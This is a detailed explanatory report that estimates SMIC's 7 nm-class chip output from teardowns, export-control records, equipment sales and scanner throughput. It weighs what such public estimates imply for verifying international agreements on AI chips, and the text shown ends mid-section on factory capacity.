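# Estimating SMIC's advanced chip output from public evidence, and what it shows about verification

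## What is being estimated, and why SMIC is a test case

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips other firms design). Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of sales in China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Much of that business is in older kinds of chip. The production lines that matter for AI make chips about as dense as the 7-nanometre family of TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader. "7 nm" names a generation and does not measure anything on the chip, so "7 nm-class" is the safer term. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

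SMIC's best-known customer is Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and the Ascend series of AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's in China. SMIC's 7 nm-class output therefore largely determines how much AI hardware China can make for itself. SMIC does not publish that output, so outsiders estimate it from dismantled phones, equipment purchases, company accounts, memory supply and press reports. Their estimates for the same year differ by a factor of about four.

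### The sanctions on Huawei and SMIC

US export controls explain what equipment SMIC lacks, and probably much of its silence. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List. Selling US-controlled goods to a listed organisation requires a licence. BIS's main reason, given in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), was a federal indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran.

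The listing did not work as intended, because Huawei kept designing chips and foundries outside China kept making them with American machinery. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that foreign plants made from HiSilicon's designs using US technology. That August, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed most of the remaining gaps. Huawei lost its foreign foundries and now needed one in China. It had used the interval to stockpile. Even so, its revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 study of the two companies by the Washington think tank CSIS.

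BIS added SMIC itself to the Entity List in December 2020. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's policy of fusing military and civilian industry, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military suppliers. By default, BIS would refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case. Hardly any machine is needed only for those chips. Industry sources told CSIS that plants can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one generation to the next. CSIS also cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. The listing did block extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government had reportedly already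 agreed to keep them out of China.

The United States went much further on 7 October 2022, restricting equipment, parts and American expertise for any Chinese plant making logic chips at roughly 16 nm or below. Japanese equipment controls followed in July 2023 and Dutch ones in September. On 29 August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone whose main processor SMIC had made on a 7 nm-class process.

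The restrictions have kept growing since. A December 2024 package added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Department of Commerce Significantly Expands Controls Targeting Indigenous Production*. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that the package's rules named certain SMIC affiliates. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers remote access to AI chips and narrows the ways foundries may clear chips from designers without US approval.

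### From a design to a packaged chip

Engineers draw a chip as a stack of patterns in specialised software. The foundry copies each pattern onto a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. It then builds the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light through the mask, wash away part of the film, and etch or add material where the wafer is bare. After hundreds of steps, the wafer holds a grid of identical circuits. Testers mark the ones that work, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate circuits, called dies.

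At that point a phone processor needs little more than its casing, but an AI chip also needs fast memory to supply its logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with large amounts of data. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic. An assembly plant mounts the logic and memory together on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires. The finished package is called a unit. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one logic die per unit, and its successor, the 910C, has two. People use "chip" for both a die and a unit, and counts can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

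### Printing 7 nm-class layers without EUV

SMIC has only deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography in production, and DUV light is too coarse to print the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip in one go. The limit comes from optics:

half the spacing between repeating lines = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, so in theory the closest lines they can print in one exposure are about 72 nm apart. In practice, factories do somewhat worse. TSMC's 7 nm generation has metal lines about 40 nm apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine can print such lines in a single exposure.

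Chipmakers can get around the limit with multi-patterning. In its simplest form, the plant prints and etches every other line, then prints the lines in between with a second mask. Another version prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and dissolves the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each one. TSMC used multi-patterning to reach mass production at 7 nm by 2018 without EUV. But every extra exposure takes up machine time, and every extra step is another chance for dust or a slight misalignment to ruin a die. Estimating how many wafers SMIC makes therefore requires knowing how many times each wafer passes through its DUV machines, as well as how many machines it owns.

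SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. It used the first to make chips for cryptocurrency mining and the second to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor. The third is SMIC's densest process in mass production, according to the research group Epoch AI, which compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's in 2026.

### The production equation

Nearly every estimate of SMIC's AI chip output, whatever its sources, comes down to one line of arithmetic:

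**units = wafers started × allocation × gross dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per unit**

*Wafers started* is the number of 7 nm-class wafers that SMIC begins in the period. *Allocation* is the share of those wafers that goes to the product in question. Allocation matters more each year. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes fifteen Chinese chip firms competing for the same lines, and phone processors need wafers too.

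*Gross dies per wafer* counts every complete die on the disc, working or not. It follows from geometry. For a die of area A in square millimetres, a common approximation is

gross dies ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

where the first term divides the wafer's area by the die's and the second takes off the incomplete dies around the rim. Epoch AI puts the logic dies of the 910C at about 665 mm² each and those of the newer Ascend 950 at about 400 mm². The formula gives roughly 80 of the larger dies per wafer and 143 of the smaller.

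*Yield* is the share of those dies that work. Larger dies have lower yields because each covers more area where a defect can land, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the die for the 950. *Packaging yield* is the share of units that survive assembly. *Dies per unit* is one for the 910B and two for the 910C.

As an illustration, using round numbers that are not estimates of SMIC's performance, 1,000 wafers would hold 80,000 gross dies of the 910C's size. At a yield of 50%, 40,000 of them work, enough for 20,000 two-die units. If 90% of those survive packaging, the output is 18,000 units. An estimator repeats this calculation for each product and adds the results. Dies from any other foundry must be counted separately, which matters here because a teardown (opening a purchased chip and examining it under a microscope) found logic dies from TSMC in the 910C.

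A buyer with a microscope can measure the die and count how many are in a package. The other four terms are hidden inside SMIC and its partners, and errors in them multiply because the equation is a product. If one analyst's estimate of each of the four is 1.4 times another's, their final answers differ by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8, even if neither made a wild assumption. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the typical gap would be closer to a factor of two.

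### Five quantities that writers confuse

Capacity is the number of wafers a factory could start in a month with its equipment, and wafers started is the number it does start. James reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so the two numbers are close overall, but that percentage is an average across all its factories and may not hold for the advanced lines. Good dies are those that pass testing. There are fewer finished units than good dies, and a shortage of HBM can leave good dies in storage. Units shipped are those that reach customers, and their number may differ from the number finished if Huawei builds up stock.

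These quantities also differ in timing. When Epoch AI estimates how many finished Ascend chips a supply of memory wafers will yield, it assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing assembly. Logic wafers also take months, so some wafers started in one year become finished chips in the next.

The figure of 35,000 wafers per month shows how easily different measures of capacity can be confused. The CSIS study gives it as SMIC's target for SN1, its 14 nm plant in Shanghai, and as the planned 7 nm capacity of the neighbouring plant, SN2, with no date specified. It also cites one industry source who gave the same figure for the two plants' actual combined capacity in 2023, with about a third of it on 7 nm. CSIS distinguishes the three uses, but a reader who remembers only the number could overestimate 7 nm capacity in 2023 by a factor of about three.

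CSIS also calculates that if SN2 ran at 35,000 wafers per month, with 550 phone processors per wafer and a 100% yield, it would supply 231 million phones a year. At the time, Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024. The first figure is a ceiling under perfect conditions and the second is a sales forecast, so neither is an estimate of what SMIC made. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascend AI chips for 2025 also needs careful reading, because it counts units, which could contain up to 1.6 million logic dies, some of them made by TSMC.

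### Why an agreement on AI chips would need the number

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check on one another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that they should mainly track AI chips and the supply chain behind them, and rely less on finding secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and developers may increasingly be able to spread one training run over many small sites, but the chip supply chain is narrow. Under their approach, governments would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabrication plants, and then keep track of them.

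Inspectors can confirm that every chip on such a register is where its owner says it is and still miss chips that were never registered. To check that the register is complete, they need to know how many chips the foundry made, and they need a way to test the foundry's own count. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and at least some participation by the monitored countries. SMIC is a test case for how much outsiders can learn without any such participation.

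SMIC is a good test case for estimating chip output from public evidence. It is large and the only Chinese foundry of its class, so an estimate for SMIC comes close to an estimate for the country. Analysts, journalists, investors and governments follow it closely. It lets no outside inspectors count its wafers, and CSIS found no public data on how fast its SN2 fab was adding capacity.

SMIC also has good reason to hide its advanced output, since an accurate wafer count would show US officials where their export controls are failing. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had used a network of shell companies to deceive American exporters, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis accused it of buying machines for 28 nm production and moving them to 7 nm. Other sources told CSIS that the rumours about diverted machines were entirely false, and CSIS had seen no proof either way. However, Chinese state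 media celebrated the Mate 60 Pro as evidence that sanctions had failed, and a country that wants to make that point may be happy for foreigners to overestimate its output. An estimator therefore cannot assume that SMIC's actual output is higher than the public evidence suggests.

SMIC is an imperfect test case for verification because it has signed no agreement on AI chips, and any concealment is aimed at sanctions officials. A foundry trying to cheat inspectors might work much harder to hide its output. Accurate estimates of SMIC's output would therefore be encouraging, but they would not prove that verification would work. Poor estimates would be a fairly serious warning, since SMIC has been watched closely for years.

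### Three grades of success

The easiest task for outside observers is detecting that a process exists. They have done this repeatedly by buying products and examining the chips inside. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports a recent teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. Detection can be late, though. According to CSIS, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest and possibly a year earlier.

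Estimating volume within a known margin is harder, largely because the margin itself is hard to establish. An estimate of 800,000 units is of little use to an inspector who cannot tell whether the true number might be 400,000 or 1.6 million. SMIC has never released the real figure, so nobody can check the estimates against it. The best available check is whether methods that share no data produce similar estimates.

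The hardest grade, and the one an agreement would depend on, is noticing production above a declared amount. If a foundry declares one million units and makes 1.2 million, and outside estimates are accurate to within 30% either way, the extra 200,000 fall within the margin of error. A foundry that knew the margin could keep its cheating within it. Inspectors could act on smaller discrepancies, but they would then accuse honest foundries more often. They need to know the smallest detectable excess, which is the least production above the declared amount that an estimate would reveal at a stated rate of error.

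## Identifying SMIC's process from chips bought on the market

SMIC has published no roadmap for its 7 nm-class processes. Outsiders' most reliable knowledge of them comes from laboratories that bought products containing SMIC chips and took the chips apart. The best known is TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells its findings to technology companies. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has recently built a rival laboratory in Oregon.

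### How a teardown works

In a teardown, technicians open a device bought on the market, find the processor and X-ray its package to see how it fits together. In a phone, the memory often sits on top of the processor, so they remove the memory first, then strip off the rest of the package and photograph the bare die. They photograph the top layer of wiring, remove the layers between it and the transistor gates near the bottom, and then photograph the gates.

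The photographs show the die's area, its layout and any markings. Markings are weak evidence of who made a chip. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process Digital*, the Kirin 9000S, the SMIC-made processor in the Mate 60 Pro, had markings similar to those on TSMC-made Kirin 9000 chips from 2020 and 2021. TechInsights attributed the Kirin 9000S to SMIC based on other features of the die, which it did not name in its announcement. Yole Group, a market-research firm that also takes chips apart, confirmed only that the chip was manufactured differently from the Kirin 9000, and "assumed" that the process was SMIC's N+2.

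To measure the process, technicians cut slices of the chip thin enough for electrons to pass through and examine them under an electron microscope. They cut in two perpendicular directions because the fins (upright ridges of silicon that carry the current) run at right angles to the gates that switch them. They also identify the materials from the X-rays the sample gives off. At this scale, it is easy to mistake one part of the chip for another. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis mistook one slice of a Kirin 9030 for an unusual kind of graphics logic, until the X-ray readings showed that the cut had landed on adjacent memory.

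The most important measurements are spacings. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and a metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next within a layer. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits placed in rows, and the cell height is the height of a row.

Transistor density follows from the gate pitch and the cell height. Ahmad and Wagner average two common circuits, with a weight of 60% on a small logic gate (a two-input NAND) and 40% on a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Their published densities fit a NAND with four transistors in a width of three gate pitches and a flip-flop with 32 transistors in a width of 19, so that

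density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) ≈ 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

with lengths in micrometres and density in millions of transistors per square millimetre. For N+3, a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm give 113.4. If both measurements were 1% too large, the density would come out about 2% too low, which is a tiny error by the standards of the production equation.

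The table compares SMIC's two later processes with N6, a process in TSMC's 7 nm family. SemiAnalysis measured N6 in a cheap MediaTek phone chip. The N+2 spacings and the M1 figure for N6 were calculated from percentage differences that Ahmad and Wagner report, and the N+2 density comes from the formula. M0 is the lowest layer of wiring.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
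| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Density (million/mm²) | 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The spacings also show roughly how SMIC printed each layer. The sidewall technique described earlier halves the spacing that one DUV exposure can print, allowing spacings down to about 38 or 40 nm. A spacing of 32.5 nm is too small for that, so SMIC most likely used the sidewall step twice, turning lines 130 nm apart into lines 32.5 nm apart. That method tends to leave slightly uneven lines, and Ahmad and Wagner found M0 wires that alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

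Ahmad and Wagner say that their slices, viewed under a microscope, distinguish double from quadruple patterning but do not reveal the wavelength of light SMIC used. Abt, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, wrote for TechInsights that nobody can identify the specific manufacturing tools from a finished chip. The belief that SMIC makes these chips without EUV therefore rests partly on what ASML has and has not shipped to China. Still, the patterning matters a good deal for counting wafers. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks for N+3.

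### The bitcoin chip that revealed N+1

The first SMIC 7 nm-class chip to reach a laboratory came from a bitcoin-mining machine sold by MinerVa Semiconductor, a company registered in Canada with three Chinese directors. On 19 July 2022, TechInsights announced in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" for the chip. A later comparison with TSMC's process confirmed this. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights based the classification on the size of the standard cells, although the gates, fins and wires were more widely spaced than on some rival processes. The public documents did not give the metal pitch.

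Each mining machine held 360 of these chips, which measured only 19.3 mm² each. According to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, TechInsights bought the chip on the open market, and MinerVa said it had been in production since July 2021. That puts public identification about 12 months after first production.

The delay may have been longer. Asia Times found that Compute North, an American cryptocurrency company, had written on 5 April 2021 that the miner used "the latest SMIC 7nm chip". This was three months before the production date MinerVa gave, so either SMIC started earlier or Compute North was promoting a machine that did not yet exist in quantity. An earlier start is plausible because Wccftech's *China’s Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC’s Chip Designs Say Reports* cites a 2020 letter in which a SMIC executive expected 7 nm production in April 2021. If production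 began then, the delay was about 15 months.

Laboratory work took up little of that time. TechInsights appears to number its reports by year and month, and the earliest of its detailed MinerVa reports is numbered 2205, so the analysis was probably under way by May 2022. A supplier's statement that SMIC was making 7 nm chips had been public for most of the preceding year, but apparently no laboratory had checked it. Industry insiders were less surprised than the newspapers. Clarke points out in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that they had long known of finished designs for the process.

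Compute North wrote that MinerVa had previously sold the machine only to private industrial clients and was now offering it worldwide. If MinerVa had kept selling only to those clients, TechInsights might not have been able to buy the machine and make its find.

### N+2 in a phone

The next identification did not depend on luck. Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023 and advertised its satellite calls, but Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) notes that the specifications gave no information about the processor's power. TechInsights analysed the phone in about 24 hours and shared its report with Reuters on 4 September, six days after the release.

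Its analysts measured the die at 107 mm², only 2% larger than that of the TSMC-made Kirin 9000. Early laboratory results placed the process between SMIC's 14 nm generation and other foundries' 5 nm processes. The analysts then identified it as 7 nm-class from its gate, fin and lower metal pitches. It was more capable than the process used for the MinerVa chip, because a phone processor needs a lot of dense on-chip memory and a bitcoin chip needs very little.

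The six-day delay is measured from the first sale, and SMIC had begun production before that. If Epoch AI's figure of five months from memory wafer to finished AI chip roughly holds for a phone processor, SMIC started the first wafers for the Mate 60 Pro by about the end of March 2023, and the delay from the start of production was at least five months. It could be much longer, since nobody outside the companies knows when N+2 first worked or how long Huawei stockpiled chips before the launch.

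### Two laptop rumours

Teardowns can also disprove claims about which process made a chip. In May 2025 Huawei launched the MateBook Fold, a laptop with the Kirin X90 processor. A Chinese television channel described the X90 as a 5 nm chip, and Notebookcheck's *Huawei's newest Kirin X90 chip allegedly manufactured on new SMIC 5 nm* reasoned that, if so, SMIC had very likely made it on N+3. On 23 June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the process was N+2, which SMIC had been using for nearly two years.

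An earlier rumour that SMIC had a 5 nm process concerned the Kirin 9006C, a 5 nm-class chip in another Huawei laptop. TSMC had made the chip, reportedly in 2020, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. Anyone who assumed that the chip was made when the laptop went on sale, or that Huawei's current foundry had made everything Huawei was selling, would have wrongly credited SMIC with a generation of progress.

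TechInsights concluded from the X90 that SMIC had probably not yet developed a 5 nm-equivalent process that it could run at scale. One laptop without an N+3 chip is weak evidence for that, because Huawei might have chosen the older process for cost or reliability, or designed the chip too early to use the new one. An N+3 chip was on sale within six months.

### N+3, measured twice

On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's new N+3 process in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Industry observers had guessed for months whether the chip was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights found that N+3 was a scaled-down version of SMIC's existing process, still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list that October, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s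 Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*, but the company was evidently still able to obtain a phone.

TechInsights again published soon after the phone went on sale. SemiAnalysis opened a Mate 80 Pro Max whose memory package bore a date code for week 45 of 2025, in early November, which suggests Huawei was assembling these phones about a month before TechInsights published. SMIC must have started the processor wafers earlier, by about June if the same five-month rule holds. It had therefore probably begun N+3 production for the phone around the time TechInsights inferred from the X90 that N+3 was not ready.

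Ahmad and Wagner published SemiAnalysis's measurements on 14 June 2026. The headline figure was an M0 pitch of 32.5 nm, smaller than the 36 nm on Intel's newest processors, which use a process called 18A. They warn that this doesn't mean SMIC has overtaken Intel, because M0 wires only connect transistors within a cell and, by their measure, N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A. TSMC's N6 is a fairer comparison, and SMIC has slightly exceeded its density, but with a more complicated process that has more chances for error.

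Outside measurement matters because companies count transistors differently. Huawei puts the Kirin 9030 Pro at about 155 million transistors per square millimetre, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). That is 37% above SemiAnalysis's figure. Memory may explain the difference. SemiAnalysis estimates that N+3's densest memory cell fits six transistors into 0.026 square micrometres, or about 230 million per square millimetre, so a count that includes memory will be higher than one based on logic alone.

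The newest case is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance*). The analysis firm Kurnal Insights published die photographs 23 days later, showing two stacked dies of 120.65 mm² each. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the computing die is made on N+3 and the cache die on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Each processor uses 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. An estimate that counts one die per phone would miss half of the dies in these processors.

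### From one chip to a production volume

A teardown makes it possible to estimate gross dies per wafer, one term of the production equation, precisely. TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000S at 10.50 × 10.23 mm inside its protective edge seal and 10.66 × 10.39 mm for the full die. The full die is the relevant size here, and the approximation given earlier yields 575 dies per wafer for it, compared with 594 for the smaller size. Using the smaller size by mistake would cause an error of only about 3%.

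A laboratory can't determine wafers started, yield or allocation by examining a chip from a phone. The die would look the same whether SMIC had made ten thousand or ten million. It also can't be used to work out the yield, because every die on sale has already passed its tests.

Analysts of the MinerVa chip, for example, disagreed about how much SMIC could produce. TechInsights called the chip a "low-volume production product", and Abt expected SMIC's capability to be "very limited" because making 7 nm chips without EUV is so complex. SemiAnalysis looked at the same findings and wrote that SMIC had started mass production and should be able to reach very large volumes over time. Both views were reasonable guesses, but neither was based on anything visible on the die. A year later, SMIC was supplying chips for Huawei's flagship phone.

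A chip in a mass-market phone is better evidence of volume than a chip in a mining machine, and the evidence is stronger the more phones there are. One million Mate 60 Pros would need one million good dies, which means about 1,900 wafers at a yield of 90%, 3,500 at 50%, or 8,700 at 20%. A pilot run of 100 wafers at 50% would supply fewer than 29,000 phones, far too few for a national launch. An estimator can therefore infer from nationwide sales that the chip was made in volume, if "volume" means at least a few thousand wafers in total, but not whether SMIC was starting 3,000 or 30,000 wafers per month.

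The number of phones also has to come from another source. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* estimates that Huawei shipped 43 million smartphones in 2023, but that figure covers all its models, and Huawei had turned to Qualcomm processors for its flagships after losing access to TSMC. A new chip may also go into only a few expensive models. IT之家 reports that within the Mate 90 series, Huawei has limited the Kirin 9050 Pro to the Pro Max and above, and cites a commentator who suspects that too many of the stacked packages are failing.

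The process is also becoming weaker evidence of which company made a chip. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong on the government's instructions. Once Hua Hong is producing chips with these processes, a laboratory that finds N+3 spacings in a chip will know that it is Chinese but may need other evidence to identify the manufacturer.

### Chips that nobody can buy

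All the successful identifications above relied on products that anyone could order. AI chips are harder to get because most go into servers for large companies and few are sold in shops. Laboratories have nevertheless obtained some of Huawei's Ascend chips and discovered TSMC's dies in them. A government that wanted to keep a chip secret could send it only to guarded data centres, forbid resale and destroy broken units. Teardown laboratories would then have no sample, so the lack of a teardown report would be very weak evidence that the chip didn't exist.

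Large secret programmes would still face some risk of discovery. If each chip had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of ending up in a laboratory, a run of 100,000 chips would have a 63% chance of discovery, and a run of 10,000 about a 10% chance. These figures probably overstate the risk because they assume independence. A government that guards one data centre well will probably guard the others well too, so the chips are likely to stay hidden together.

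Under an agreement on AI chips, the most likely form of cheating may be to run more wafers through a declared line rather than to use a secret process. The extra chips would have the same pitches, cell height and die area as the legal ones, so inspectors could not tell them apart under a microscope. A register of individual chips, of the kind Scher and Thiergart's approach would need, would let inspectors distinguish them. If every declared chip had an identity that inspectors could check and that was hard to forge, a single unregistered chip on the market would prove that there was undeclared production, but not how much.

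## Estimating wafer capacity from equipment and factories

A dismantled chip can't show how many others came off the same line, so analysts usually begin with the factory when estimating how many wafers are started. Every thousand wafers per month of capacity requires a certain number of machines of each kind, and many of those machines come from a few foreign companies that publish their sales. An analyst who knew which machines served SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, and how often each wafer passed through them, could easily calculate the lines' capacity. But the public records cover machines entering China as a whole, and the calculation requires the number operating in a few buildings.

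### Records of machines and buildings

Customs data are the most detailed public source. China's customs service publishes the number and value of imported chipmaking machines each month, by type of machine, country of origin and province of the importer. An analyst can see that lithography machines from the Netherlands went to Shanghai, but not who bought them or which model they were. The data also don't show whether a machine later moved from one Chinese plant to another. In the SemiAnalysis study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) add that restricted tools can reach China through third countries. That makes it harder to check China's import figures against the exporting countries' figures.

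Toolmakers' accounts cover more kinds of equipment. ASML makes most of the world's immersion scanners, the DUV lithography machines that hold water under the lens to print finer lines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, specialise in machines that deposit and etch films. Japan's Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it. All four report revenue by region, and Patel and colleagues put China's share well above 40% at many key suppliers. But the figures for China include sales to memory makers, plants that make only older chips, and the Chinese factories of foreign companies.

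Converting equipment spending into wafer capacity requires another guess, about how much equipment each unit of capacity needs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% in a year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If the equipment for 1,000 wafers per month costs a round $200 million, $7.3 billion buys 36,500 wafers per month of capacity. At $300 million, it buys about 24,000. Both figures hold only if all the machines went into 7 nm-class production, but Patel and colleagues say that Huawei bought some of its tools to take apart and copy.

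Buildings set a separate limit on capacity, because a plant can't hold more machines than fit in its cleanroom. Satellite images show when a building goes up, how large it is, and when cooling equipment and power lines appear, but not what is inside. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in early 2025, quotes a Shenzhen investor saying that anyone can look up Huawei's new lithography research site in the city on Google Earth. A viewer would see a large new complex, but would need other sources to learn that it was a laboratory.

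A factory of known size may not make advanced chips. In August 2026, the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce described a plant that the foundry Hua Hong is building in Wuxi with a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers per month. That is more than most estimates of SMIC's entire 7 nm-class capacity in 2025, but the plant is for "specialty" processes, which generally means older kinds of chip such as power controllers.

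### From scanners to wafers

Lithography is a good place to start, because every patterned layer passes through a lithography machine and the machines' speeds are public. The calculation is

**wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ immersion exposures per wafer**

It divides the number of exposures that the scanners can make in a month by the number that each wafer needs.

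The scanner's speed is the best-documented term. *EUV Lithography System* (2015), which despite its title announces an immersion scanner, rates that scanner, the NXT:1980Di, at 275 wafers per hour. Raaijmakers (2021) gives 175 for ASML's machines from about 2010, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* gives 295 for a newer one.

Working hours are less certain. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the machine is available more than 97% of the time, or about 708 of the 730 hours in an average month. At full speed, it would make 195,000 exposures in that time. Factories make fewer because scanners wait between batches and slow down for some jobs. ASML's reported record for the NXT:2000i, which has the same rated speed, is 4,600 wafers per day. That is 140,000 per month, equivalent to 509 hours at full speed.

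Multi-patterning may add further delays. ASML says the NXT:1980Di can align successive exposures to within 1.6 nm if the wafer returns to the same machine, but only to within 2.5 nm if it goes to another. A plant that needs the better alignment has to let wafers wait for a particular scanner, even if others are free.

The exposure count is the hardest term to estimate because SMIC does not publish it. TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, is a reasonable guide because it also used only DUV. WikiChip reports that N7 uses the sidewall technique twice for the fins, once for the gates and once for each of the five finest metal layers, and a single exposure for layers whose wires are at least 76 nm apart. Each layer made with the sidewall technique needs one exposure for the temporary lines and at least one more to cut the resulting lines to length. SMIC may need more, since a post on the industry forum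 SemiWiki puts critical metal layers on N+2 at four exposures each.

The table gives low, middle and high counts based on these figures. The entries for contacts, vias (the vertical connections between metal layers) and upper layers are illustrative guesses.

| Layers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gates | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Contacts to the transistors | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Five finest metal layers | 10 | 15 | 20 |
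| Vias between them | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Wider layers above | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Immersion exposures per wafer** | **24** | **34** | **45** |

With ten scanners and the middle count, the formula gives

10 × 275 × 509 ÷ 34 ≈ 41,000 wafers per month

Each scanner therefore supports about 4,100 wafers per month. The next table varies the number of scanners and the exposure count.

| Scanners | 24 exposures | 34 exposures | 45 exposures |
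|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,000 | 21,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 58,000 | 41,000 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 117,000 | 82,000 | 62,000 |

The exposure count alone changes the estimate by a factor of almost two. The number of scanners has a larger effect, because outsiders know it less well and the estimate is proportional to it. If the ten scanners were old models running at 175 wafers per hour, the middle estimate would fall from 41,000 to 26,000. Since 4,600 wafers per day is a record, an ordinary factory would probably produce less than every figure in the table.

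The exposure count also changes as SMIC improves its process. TSMC uses EUV to print some layers of N6, which N+3 roughly matches in density. SMIC has to print each of those layers with several DUV exposures, so moving to N+3 could reduce the number of wafers the same scanners can handle. The SemiWiki post suggests that SMIC might still keep the finest layer at four exposures if it uses materials that let it cut some lines without damaging their neighbours. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, a Substack post by chentfred, describes a SMIC patent application for a method that also reduces the count, because it uses one mask for two purposes. The application doesn't show that SMIC uses the method in production.

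### Scanners were not the bottleneck

The formula gives the capacity of the scanners, and a factory can't run faster than its slowest group of machines. A fuller version would repeat the calculation for each group and take the lowest result:

capacity = the smallest value, across all types of machine, of (machines × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ passes per wafer)

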